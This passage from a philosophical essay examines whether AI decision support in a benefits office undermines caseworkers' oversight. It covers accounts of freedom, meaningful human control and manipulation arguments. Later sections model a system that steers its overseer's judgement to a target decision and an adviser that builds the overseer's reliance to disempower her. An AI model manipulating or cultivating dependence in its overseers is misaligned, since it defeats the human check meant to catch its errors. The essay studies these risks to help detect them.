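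On this account, the flag matters less than the people who enforce it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers, which puts their licences at risk and can lead to prosecution. Such a doctor can do otherwise, and may easily recognise a bad recommendation, but her freedom in Pettit's sense depends on whether she can contest the label before someone who has to listen.

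The claimant has an even stronger complaint of this kind, because the office can cut off her income. If her caseworker follows every flag, she is at the mercy of whoever sets the system's thresholds.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the five accounts to four people who each click "stop".

| | Weighs the flag against the file | Follows every flag; the reject button works | Reads the file; a hidden device would have forced "stop" | Doubts the flag; fears a penalty for overriding |
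|---|---|---|---|---|
| List's three conditions | Free | Free | Not free | Free |
| Frankfurt's endorsement | Free, if content to work this way | Free, if content to work this way | Free | Not free, if she would rather not act from fear |
| Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control | In control | Not in control at the click, but answerable for the habit | In control | In control, if a stronger reason would outweigh the fear |
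| Pettit's freedom from arbitrary power | Free, if nobody can punish her at will | Free, if nobody can punish him at will | Not free | Not free, if managers can punish her at will |
| A check on the system? | Yes | No | No | No |

The flag influences the caseworker who weighs it against the file, but she can still be free on every account. Influence alone is therefore not enough to establish premise 3. But under each account, at least one person who provides no check on the system also counts as free or in control. An office could therefore respect its caseworkers' freedom in any one of these senses and still have no oversight.

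### Control over the whole arrangement

*Meaningful human control* began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons and won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built a definition from Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They apply the theory to the whole system of people, software and interfaces that leads to a decision, and they set two necessary conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

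Tracking requires the arrangement to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and wouldn't believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a fraud system that relied on recent changes of address could do just as well on most files but wrongly flag an honest claimant who had moved house.

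Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to a suitable person. Veluwenkamp (2022) divides this into three conditions. There must be at least one person in the system's design history or use, she must have the mental and physical capacities the role demands, and she must be adequately aware of the role and her responsibility. She needn't meet these conditions at the moment things go wrong. For example, a crash can trace back to a drunk driver who couldn't control the car, because he could have controlled his drinking. If a caseworker has forty seconds per claim, a wrongful stop may trace back to the manager who set the pace.

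Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons that the arrangement tracks to be those of designers or legislators rather than the overseer's. A benefits office whose caseworkers approved every recommendation without scrutiny could therefore be under meaningful human control in principle, provided that the software responded well to the relevant reasons and someone upstream could answer for it. This weakens the sceptic's case in one way, because human control might survive even where the caseworker has lost her independence, but it will do little to satisfy anyone who wanted her to contribute to the decision.

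Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. He argues that control requires tracking normative reasons, because people can be wrong about the reasons they have. The flag gives the caseworker a motivating reason, her belief that the claimant hid income. If the income belongs to someone else with the same name, there is no corresponding normative reason, and software that carried out her intentions perfectly would also carry out her mistake.

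### When reasons don't settle the answer

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that tests of this kind depend on reasons favouring one option, which they often don't. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law ought to decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

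Tracking is harder when reasons have no common unit, because an engineer who wants software to weigh them has to invent one. Kozlovski finds it absurd to imagine a decision-support system calculating the ideal response to a mutiny. Tracing is harder too. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites her age, the doctor still can't explain why A was chosen over B, because other factors favoured B. The doctor may also be less inclined to contest the recommendation when both choices look reasonable.

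A claim is either fraudulent or not, but while the office doesn't know which, there is often no single right decision about whether to keep paying it. Stopping the payment risks an honest person's rent, and continuing it risks public money. In the 30 unclear claims described earlier, the caseworker went along with the system's flag but would otherwise have let the payments continue. If the reasons permit either choice, she made no mistake in any of the 30, and reviewing the cases one by one would find nothing wrong. But all 30 decisions followed the flag, so whoever set the system's threshold in effect decided how the office treats doubtful claimants.

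(Kozlovski mentions a proposal that systems should give no recommendation in such cases. He thinks this could severely limit their use if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang's alternative is that a person can commit herself to one of the options and thereby give herself a reason for it. That works better for a career than for someone else's rent.)

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

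An experiment with a simulated delivery drone gives some reason to doubt that overseers can tell their offices whether a decision is still theirs. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reported the results on autonomy and performance, and *Don't blame me* (February 2026) reported those on responsibility.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous drone. Towards the end of each video, a tone signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind or a failed camera. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on the group, all six were selectable, or a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable. In the tenth,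 every action led to a crash.

Participants rated their autonomy and the meaningfulness of the work on seven-point scales after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights. After the final crash, they also rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for it.

People with a single option made the best decisions, as expected, since that option was always right. They also decided fastest, but felt less autonomous. The gap in estimated average autonomy between people with one option and people with six was small after the first flight (4.3 versus 4.8) and larger after the ninth (4.2 versus 5.1). People with one option also found the work less meaningful, though no less fun. The researchers found no significant differences in overall autonomy or accuracy among the groups with two, four and six options.

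Felt responsibility followed a similar pattern. People with one option felt less responsible for the final crash than each of the other groups, and those groups didn't differ significantly from one another. (The paper is less clear about how responsible participants held the AI. Its abstract reports no change between groups, but the results include a significant one.)

Having more buttons did not make anyone actually more responsible for the crash, because nobody in any group could have saved the tenth drone. People with two or more buttons presumably thought they had pressed the wrong one. *Don't blame me* concludes that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but none of them had one for the crash they were rating. A safer conclusion is that felt responsibility depends on *apparent* choice. If so, an office could make its caseworkers feel responsible by adding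 buttons that do nothing for the claimant, and *Don't blame me* itself warns against such pseudo-choices.

Among participants with at least two options, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should take motivation seriously. But participants learned after every flight whether they had saved the drone, and only then rated their autonomy, so success may have made them feel autonomous rather than the other way round.

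### Two arguments that deference harms autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues argue that decision support can damage a professional's autonomy within her field without affecting it elsewhere. They divide this autonomy into *skilled competence*, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and *authentic value-formation*, the ability to form values there that are genuinely her own.

They argue that competence suffers immediately because AI systems seldom show when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding his breath and will pause the scan. A caseworker has no such sign that a flag is outside what the system can handle, and the 87% is little help because AI systems can be wildly wrong with high confidence, so she can't tell when to rely on the system or question it. Competence can also fade over the years. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported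 that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that people's values change all the time, but propose that a change is authentic only if the person can in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite evidence that AI can influence people without their noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about social media with a biased writing assistant, and afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

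These findings support a lasting influence, but not quite the gradual, unnoticed change in values that the argument depends on. Misclassifying an image is a mistake, not a value, and both experiments measured the effect soon after exposure. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating the change in values. They also concede that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, for example, may not mind if she writes better code with help.

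Jovchevski and colleagues focus on strong automation bias, in which someone sees contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. For example, a radiologist might notice that a lung nodule has irregular edges and that the patient is a heavy smoker. He is confident that both are warning signs, but discharges the patient because the system classified the nodule as benign. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this act is non-autonomous because it is inconsistent with his own judgement.

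They admit that this argument covers only confident radiologists. A radiologist who is unsure of himself and thinks the system's judgment is usually better than his is consistent when he defers to it. For his case, they argue that autonomy includes the capacity to revise one's beliefs, so trust that stays the same however often the system errs is suspect. A single error needn't change his trust, but a long run of errors should.

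The last argument from autonomy concerns how operators see themselves. When an office demands a written justification for each override and lets routine skills decay, its operators come to believe that they have no authority to decide. On *substantive* accounts of autonomy, which require certain attitudes towards oneself, someone who believes this no longer acts autonomously.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence of how common strong automation bias is. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. They gave up their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved the estimate 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 (about 7% of the 560 estimates) as bias. But the experts didn't know in advance which changes would help. Deferring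 to a source that is usually better will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and that alone doesn't make the deference biased. Showing bias would require evidence that the expert had reason to distrust the AI on that particular sample.

Jovchevski and colleagues' argument from duty is stronger. An overseer in a high-stakes case owes the people affected a justification specific to their case. The system's general reliability is a reason to trust it, but it doesn't explain why *this* claimant should lose her income. This argument would hold even if the deference were fully autonomous, so it doesn't need premise 3.

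### Teachers, colleagues and textbooks

One reply is that people shape our judgement too, often more deeply than a colleague's passing remark about an employer's dates. The caseworker learned what fraud looks like from a trainer, a manual and a coworker. She can't remember which of her hunches came from which source, and she never checked most of what she learned. If this kind of influence were enough to make a decision someone else's, none of her decisions would be her own.

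Premise 3, then, is false as stated. A narrower version holds that an overseer's decision isn't her own if the influence has left her unable to respond to contrary reasons, or if she would reject the influence once she understood it. This version is still defensible, but both conditions can also arise with a human adviser. AI systems deserve special suspicion only if these problems happen more often with them or are harder to correct.

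People may give more credit to advice from a machine than from a person. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's record. Of those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gave little attention to their model.

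A colleague is also easier to question than the system. She hesitates, says when she is only guessing, and can explain what made her suspicious. The system's banner looks the same whether the case is routine or bizarre. Textbooks don't show doubt about a particular case either, yet nobody thinks they take away doctors' autonomy. Perhaps this is because a doctor still has to apply a textbook's general claims to the patient, whereas a flag is already a judgment about that patient.

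The difference that seems most important for oversight is that a single system trains everyone in the office at once, while human advisers disagree with one another and make different mistakes. This has little to do with any one person's freedom. Suppose that each of two caseworkers misses one wrong flag in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one wrong flag in 25. But if both learned the job from the same red banners, they may miss exactly the same ones, and a claimant who asks for a second caseworker to review her file would get the same mistake again.

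## Whether the system or the overseer is the source of the decision

A sceptic can also defend premise 3 by comparing the recommendation to hypnosis. Suppose a hypnotist gets the caseworker to click "stop". She may feel that she wanted to, but most people would say that the decision came from the hypnotist. Philosophers call the hypnotist the *source* of what she did. If a recommendation works like mild hypnosis, the system is the source of her decision, however free she feels.

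### The manipulation argument

Philosophers mostly discuss such cases to settle whether free will is compatible with determinism. *Compatibilists* think it is, and *incompatibilists* think it isn't. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the incompatibilists' manipulation argument roughly as follows:

1. A manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for the action in question.
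2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible.

Derk Pereboom supports the argument with four cases, in each of which a Professor Plum decides to kill a Ms White. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes them:

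- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum in advance to reason selfishly much of the time, and they don't manipulate him directly.
- In Case 3, a strict upbringing at home and in his community had the same effect.
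- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world who kills White for selfish reasons.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four cases. He acts in character, endorses the desire that moves him and responds to reasons. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could affect Plum's responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, he isn't in Case 4 either.

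In Alfred Mele's version, a goddess named Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic world. She creates a zygote that will become a man named Ernie because she has worked out that he will perform a certain action thirty years later. She finishes her work before Ernie is born, so nobody can object that she overrode abilities he already had.

*Hard-line* replies reject step 1 and hold that the manipulated person is responsible. Michael McKenna, for instance, starts from Case 4. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether ordinary Plum is responsible, and that if the cases don't differ, she should stay undecided about every case back to Case 1. *Soft-line* replies reject step 2 and look for a difference between manipulation and determinism, but incompatibilists can usually construct a new case without the proposed difference.

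The sceptic about oversight needs some soft-line reply to succeed, because if manipulation were no worse than any other cause, recommendations would threaten the caseworker's decisions no more than her upbringing does. The sceptic then has to show that recommendations share whatever makes manipulation worse.

### The source as the cause that holds up best

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed such a difference in 2017, using the idea of an intervention. Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* retells their argument through two men. Danny, who lives in a deterministic world, finds a wallet with $500 in it on an empty street, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny's life is the same in every detail, except that Diana assembled his zygote so that he would keep the money.

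Deery and Nahmias first ask what caused each theft. If we intervene to set Danny's decision to "return the wallet", there is no theft, so his decision was a cause. The same is true of Manny's decision, and Diana's decision was also a cause of Manny's theft.

They then compare how well the link between each cause and the theft holds up when other things change, which they call *causal invariance*. The link from X to Y is stronger than the link from W to Y if it meets two conditions:

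1. With background circumstances held fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other link does under interventions on W.
2. It predicts Y across a wider range of changes to the background circumstances.

The *causal source* of an event is the cause with the strongest link to it. Danny's decision would lead to the theft in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, but not if a police officer suddenly appeared. The officer would stop Manny too if only his decision mattered, but Diana would have foreseen the officer and arranged things differently. Torek describes a similar example in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, in which the man's sister phones with exciting news. The call distracts the ordinary thief from the wallet, but Diana made sure that her thief switched his phone off earlier that day. Diana's decision therefore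 predicts the theft across more circumstances than her thief's does, so she is the causal source.

Determinism alone doesn't have this effect. The state of the world thirty years earlier also led to Danny's theft, but only because everything in between went exactly as it did. Nothing in that past would have adjusted to make sure the theft still happened if his sister had phoned. Danny's own decision predicts the theft better than any event before his birth, so he is the source of the theft even if physics determined it.

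### Two kinds of invariance that can conflict

Tierney and Glick call the first condition *reliability* and the second *stability*, and they show that one person's decision can be the more reliable cause while another's is the more stable. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the boss's enemy on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen another method or another day and the enemy would still have died. The boss can decide only whether to hire someone, and whom. But his decision is the more stable cause. Because he is paying her, the assassin will do the job even if she catches a cold, and if she fails, he can hire someone else.

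Deery and Nahmias give no rule for weighing reliability against stability, and Tierney and Glick find a problem with every rule they try:

- If a source has to win on both, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source, and nobody is responsible for the murder.
- If winning or tying on one is enough, both are sources. But Manny's decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as Diana's, so he is a source too, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.
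- If reliability decides, the boss escapes blame.
- If stability decides, the assassin escapes blame. So might a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole, if the pothole would have caused a crash in a wider range of conditions.
- If being a source comes in degrees, Manny and Danny are sources to the same degree, because each man's decision is linked to his theft in the same way.

This shows that someone other than the source of an action can be responsible for it. One person's blame doesn't reduce another's, so the boss and the assassin can both be fully guilty.

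Tierney and Glick concede, however, that invariance is a good guide to where to intervene. Filling the pothole may prevent more crashes than lecturing drivers, whoever was to blame for the last one. The benefits office needs this guidance when deciding whether to retrain the caseworker or change the software. The idea of a causal source is therefore still useful for working out what would have to change for the decisions to change, even though it can't settle who deserves blame.

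### Detours through someone else's intentions

Buckareff draws the distinction differently. On the standard theory, an action is intentional only if the person's mental states cause it *in the right way*. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

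In another kind of deviant case, the causal chain from a person's intention to her behaviour runs through somebody else's intentional action. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and produces the motor impulses that carry them out. The person's arm moves as she intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves. The philosopher John Bishop called such chains *heteromesial*.

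Buckareff argues that Pereboom's Case 1 has the same structure. Plum sets out to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists guide the process to the conclusion they have chosen, so Plum isn't exercising intentional agency, let alone acting freely. Nobody guides the process in Case 4, so the cases differ after all. A prosthetic that replaced damaged brain tissue wouldn't undermine Plum's agency, since it would help him reach his own conclusion.

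This reply covers only direct manipulation. Buckareff leaves open what to say about Plum's programming, his upbringing and Ernie. It would also be a stretch to say that a caseworker who clicks "stop" after reading a slanted screen does so unintentionally, since she could explain her reasons to a supervisor. Buckareff accepts that someone who becomes more selfish on hearing that the home team lost is still an agent, because she is responding to her surroundings and nobody is guiding her to a chosen result. The caseworker's screen is also part of her surroundings, so the useful question is whether somebody or something is using it to guide her to a particular result. That question doesn't depend on his stronger claim that manipulated people don't act at all.

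### Why Diana couldn't exist, and why that is little comfort

In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias challenge a different part of the argument. The argument requires Diana to predict perfectly what will happen in thirty years. They argue that she couldn't do this in a world with physical laws like ours, even a deterministic one, because no information travels faster than light.

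They illustrate this with a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and should light up a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. Just as the first domino topples, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. The person who pushed the first domino could not have known about the flare. Over thirty years, such surprises can come from anywhere within thirty light-years. If a distant civilisation sends a message as Diana builds her zygote, it could arrive on the day of the theft, and Manny might stay at home to watch the news.

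Deery and Nahmias conclude that the manipulation argument could at best rule out free will in deterministic worlds with different laws from ours. An incompatibilist may reply that a thought experiment needn't be physically possible. But if Diana has to stand outside nature, it is harder to tell whether she illustrates determinism or adds a separate threat, so Deery and Nahmias's objection has some force.

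It offers the benefits office little reassurance because it concerns a manipulator who acts once and then leaves. Deery and Nahmias say it doesn't rule out *online* manipulation, in which the manipulator keeps watching and steps in when events go off course. They also note that people can predict some near-future events fairly well if they can adjust their own actions along the way. Software that reacts to what the caseworker types needs to predict only a few minutes ahead.

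Torek argues that Diana is disturbing because her control usurps Ernie's. Her control is strong and doesn't depend on how he reasons. If he had deliberated differently, she could have used other motives to bring about the same theft. This explanation doesn't require deciding who is the strongest cause. An office can check for the same kind of control by changing how the caseworker reasons and seeing whether her decisions change.

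### Three systems and one claim

In a simple model of this, the caseworker stops a payment, as before, once she rates the case for fraud at or above her threshold, t, here set at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. For one claim, the system's data support a score of s = 85. Her own findings change the score by c points, where c can be positive or negative. She has found nothing yet, so c = 0.

In the first case, the system *reports*. It shows her the 85 and the evidence behind it, and she stops the payment if s + c ≥ t.

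In the second case, she *copies*. The system shows a red flag whenever s is at least 80, and she stops every flagged payment.

In the third case, the system *steers*. Its target decision is "stop", and it has an estimate of her bar and access to her notes. It chooses the wording, order and colours on her screen to shift her impression of the claim by b points, up to 30 in either direction, and shifts it just far enough to reach the target. She stops the payment if s + c + b ≥ t.

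The table shows her decision when one thing changes and everything else stays as it was.

| Intervention | System reports | She copies | System steers towards "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| She raises her bar from 80 to 95 | Continue | Stop | Stop (b = 10) |
| A phone call takes 20 points off | Continue | Stop | Stop (b = 15) |
| A letter clearing the claimant takes 60 points off | Continue | Stop | Continue (b would have to be 55) |
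| A correction to the system's data lowers s to 55 | Continue | Continue | Stop (b = 25) |
| The office raises the flagging threshold to 90 | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| Someone switches the target to "continue" | No target | No target | Continue (b = −6) |

All three payments stop if nobody intervenes, so the office's log would again look the same in each case.

When the system reports data, the caseworker is the source of the decision. Her decision depends on her own standard and findings as well as the system's data. Correcting the data also changes her decision, but evidence is supposed to affect decisions.

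When the overseer copies the system's flag, her own beliefs about the claim don't affect the decision. Its source is the flag, which depends on the data and on whoever set the threshold. But many decisions would change at once if she stopped copying, so she is the source of the policy of copying, though not of the decision on this claim.

When the system steers the caseworker, its target determines the decision. The decision stays at "stop" when she becomes stricter, when she makes the phone call, and even when the system's own evidence collapses. No bar could have protected this claimant, because 85 plus 30 is more than 100. The letter still changes the decision, because it takes off more points than the framing can add back. The caseworker can therefore still catch glaring errors, but she no longer decides closer cases. How much control she keeps depends on how far the system can shift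 her impression, which an office would have to measure.

These verdicts depend on which facts about the caseworker we compare with the system. If we chose her final intention, she would look like a source in every row, because the click always follows it. Tierney and Glick raise the related problem that how reliable a cause looks depends on how finely we describe it. Her bar and her findings are the right facts to compare because premise 1 is about whether her own reasons can change the decision, and an intention that the system has already steered can't show that.

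The reporting system is another counterexample to premise 3, but the premise is nearly true when a system steers the overseer, at least in closer cases. When the overseer copies the recommendation, her judgement doesn't decide the claim, but the recommendation contributed only by being available to copy. The sceptic's argument applies only to offices where the software steers or the staff copy, not to oversight in general, and someone has to find out which offices those are.

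### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A system *informs* the caseworker when what it shows her doesn't depend on which decision she would make after seeing it. The reporting system would show the same 85 to a strict caseworker and a lenient one.

A system can also *persuade* without doing anything wrong. Suppose it recommends stopping a payment and argues for it, and the overseer replies that she never stops a payment without hearing from the employer. The system then obtains the employer's confirmation. It has adapted to her standard by meeting it, much as a good teacher adapts to a pupil. If the employer had said that the income belonged to somebody else, the attempt would have failed.

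*Manipulation* brings about a decision by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, whether or not the advice is true. When the caseworker raises her standard, the steering system responds with a more prominent banner or an order of facts that better suits its recommendation. Every sentence on the screen may be accurate, and the claimant may even be guilty, but the caseworker's judgement no longer works as a check because the system offsets whatever caution she brings.

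The check has to vary the evidence as well as her standards. If the claimant has confessed and the bank statements agree, she will stop the payment whether her bar is 80 or 95, even though nobody has manipulated her. An honest case for stopping the payment gets weaker when the evidence does, whereas the steering system keeps the decision at "stop" after its own evidence drops from 85 to 55. Copying produces the opposite pattern, in which the decision changes with the system's evidence but doesn't depend on her standards.

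Real systems will often mix honest reporting with presentation chosen for its effect. A recommendation might report the evidence honestly under a banner that somebody chose because it was effective. The banner works by alarming the caseworker, so it can manipulate her a little. But because it is fixed, it can't change to compensate if she learns to discount it.

### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

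Diana had a plan, whereas a fraud-detection system may have no intentions. Whether that difference matters depends on why manipulation undermines the victim's responsibility. De Marco and Cyr distinguish two soft-line answers. On *manipulator-focused* views, the reason is how the victim's action relates to the manipulator. On *bypassing* views, the reason is that the influence went around her own capacities. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* gives the example of the capacity to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

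One way to choose between them is to consider a case without a manipulator. In an example from De Marco and Cyr, Natalie is a kind person until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, then responsibility can be undermined without anyone intending it. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases nevertheless favour manipulator-focused views, but De Marco disagrees. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes a prominent proposal that makes intention part of the conditions for responsibility, so that a person deserves blame only if nobody intentionally manipulated her or determined what she did.

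Deery and Nahmias deny that a chance event like the storm manipulates anyone. The storm happens to produce a certain result but wouldn't have done so if circumstances had been different, whereas a manipulator with Diana's powers still would have.

Software that someone has selected for its results falls between Diana and the storm. Suppose the office pays its vendor for every stopped payment, and the vendor keeps whichever version of the screen produces more stops. After fifty rounds, the version still in use might show cautious caseworkers the employer's letterhead first and hurried ones only the red banner. Nobody wrote that rule, and the software doesn't intend the result any more than a thermostat intends to keep a room at 20 degrees. But if a caseworker became more cautious, her screen would change and she would still click "stop".

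On this test, something can manipulate the caseworker without any intention behind it, provided it exploits her judgement. Steady compensation for her caution is good evidence of that, and selection can produce such compensation as well as a plan can. Buckareff partly supports this conclusion, arguing that a device without intentions still undermines a person's agency if it carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. His argument covers an office that wanted more payments stopped. It fits less well if the vendor selected screens only for speed and the fastest were those that got caseworkers to stop payments without reading the file, because nobody then intended the stops. An office could still detect the steering, because a caseworker who became stricter would find herself stopping just as many payments as before.

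When the system adapts also matters. If the vendor tuned a fixed screen on last year's caseworkers, the screen suits their average habits, and a caseworker who adopts a stricter standard escapes its influence until the next update. A chatbot can adjust to her within a single conversation, even if nobody has updated it for months.

If the software has no intentions, blame has to go to people. The natural candidates are those who chose what to select for, provided that they could have foreseen the result. Changing that choice is also the most effective way to change the decisions, so here the best place to intervene and the best place to look for blame happen to coincide. (The caseworker may still share the blame if she had good reason to distrust the screen and time to check.)

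### How people judge someone who was manipulated

Manipulation arguments depend heavily on the intuition that the manipulated person isn't responsible, and psychologists have tested what triggers it. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, had 78 adults read about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version, the government had caused the shortage so that the workers would attack, and in the other, it had destroyed the food supplies by accident. The workers knew nothing of the government's plans in either version, but participants blamed them less when the government had intended the attack (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32).

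A second study, with 334 participants, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the village the government had in mind than for attacking a different one (3.89 against 4.27), and blamed the government about equally in both cases. Phillips and Shaw take this as evidence that people are sensitive to how exactly the act matches the plan.

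The second result may have a simpler explanation. In both versions, the workers had heard that the intended village had spare food. Participants may have put more blame on workers who raided a different village because those workers had less of an excuse. Phillips and Shaw partly answer this worry by reporting that differences in how much pressure participants thought the workers were under can't explain the general effect. They trace the effect to participants' belief that the government was controlling the workers.

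Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which part of manipulation lowers responsibility. Across seven experiments, they varied whether the first cause in a chain was an agent, and whether it acted intentionally, foresaw the effects, intended another person's action, intended the final outcome, and bypassed the other person's mental states. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man. In the comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, which splashes the businessman, and he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

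Several of these features affected people's judgements, but bypassing most reduced how responsible they held the manipulated person. The last experiment isolated its effect by comparing manipulators who bypassed someone's mental states with manipulators who altered the person's surroundings. A slanted screen at the benefits office alters the caseworker's surroundings but doesn't plant a desire in her as the drug does, so people might excuse her much less than they excuse the businessman, even if the system controlled her decision about as effectively.

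People might excuse her even less if nobody meant to control her. Murray and Lombrozo cite a study by Adam Feltz in which a brain tumour that "manipulated" someone reduced his perceived responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. None of these experiments involved a person following an AI system's recommendation, so applying them to caseworkers is a guess. But if the pattern carries over, a caseworker whose screen evolved through selection would get most of the blame for a wrongful stop, because people wouldn't think anyone had manipulated her. Researchers could test this by telling participants about the same wrongful stop and screen, and varying only whether the vendor had designed the screen to produce stops or had kept the version that produced the most.

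## Systems that gain from making the overseer more reliant

A caseworker who gives one flag too much weight makes at most one mistake. But she sees dozens of flags a week, possibly for years, and how readily she follows each one depends partly on the ones before it. If the developers also train the software on her reactions, the training may favour messages that make her more compliant later, even if each message looks harmless.

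Researchers have long discussed "boxing" a powerful AI system, which means letting it answer questions but not act. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines whether boxing keeps people safe when they act on the system's answers over a long period. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later, she follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

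### A model of growing reliance

Oberman's model runs in rounds. In each round, the system (the "adviser") sends a message and the person acts. With probability ε, she does what the message directs, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. If x is the state of the world, the next state follows the mixture

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t))·T₀ + ε(t)·D

Here T₀ gives the probabilities of the next state when she acts on her own, and D gives them when she follows the message. She may also agree with the adviser in rounds where she decides for herself, so the weight ε is not her rate of agreement.

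Her reliance then changes as follows:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t))

η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow, and δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round.

If ε = 0.10, η = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, reliance after one round is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.188. After two, it is 0.98 × 0.188 + 0.10 × 0.812, or about 0.265. These values are illustrative, not measured. Growth slows as the room for it shrinks, and reliance levels off where growth and fading balance, at η/(η + δ) = 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83.

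Reliance passes 0.50 in the seventh round. If the adviser then sent only plain answers, reliance would fall by 2% per round and take about 80 rounds to get from 0.50 back to 0.10.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures the person's power by how much she can secure *whatever the adviser says*. She picks the plan whose worst case is best, judged by the goals she started with:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of total value

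The total counts later rounds for less, multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay.

In his simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task that she values, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. In the benefits office, the hard task could be reading the file and the easy one clicking straight through. On her own, she always does the hard task. If an adviser always recommends the easy task, and its recommendation determines her choice in a share ε of rounds, she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round, or 0.17 at a reliance of ε = 0.83.

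Her guarantee is just as low if the adviser is benevolent and always recommends the hard task. She then gets the full value of 1 every round, but only while the advice stays good. Oberman presents this as a way to quantify Pettit's freedom from arbitrary power. It also suits oversight, because the office employs the caseworker partly for when the system is wrong.

More generally, Oberman proves that higher reliance never raises the guarantee, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do herself. Without that condition, the adviser might be limited to messages that don't benefit it. He also proves that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a reliance of 5%, this bound is 5 out of a maximum total of 10, because one bad turn can spoil many later rounds.

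### When building reliance pays

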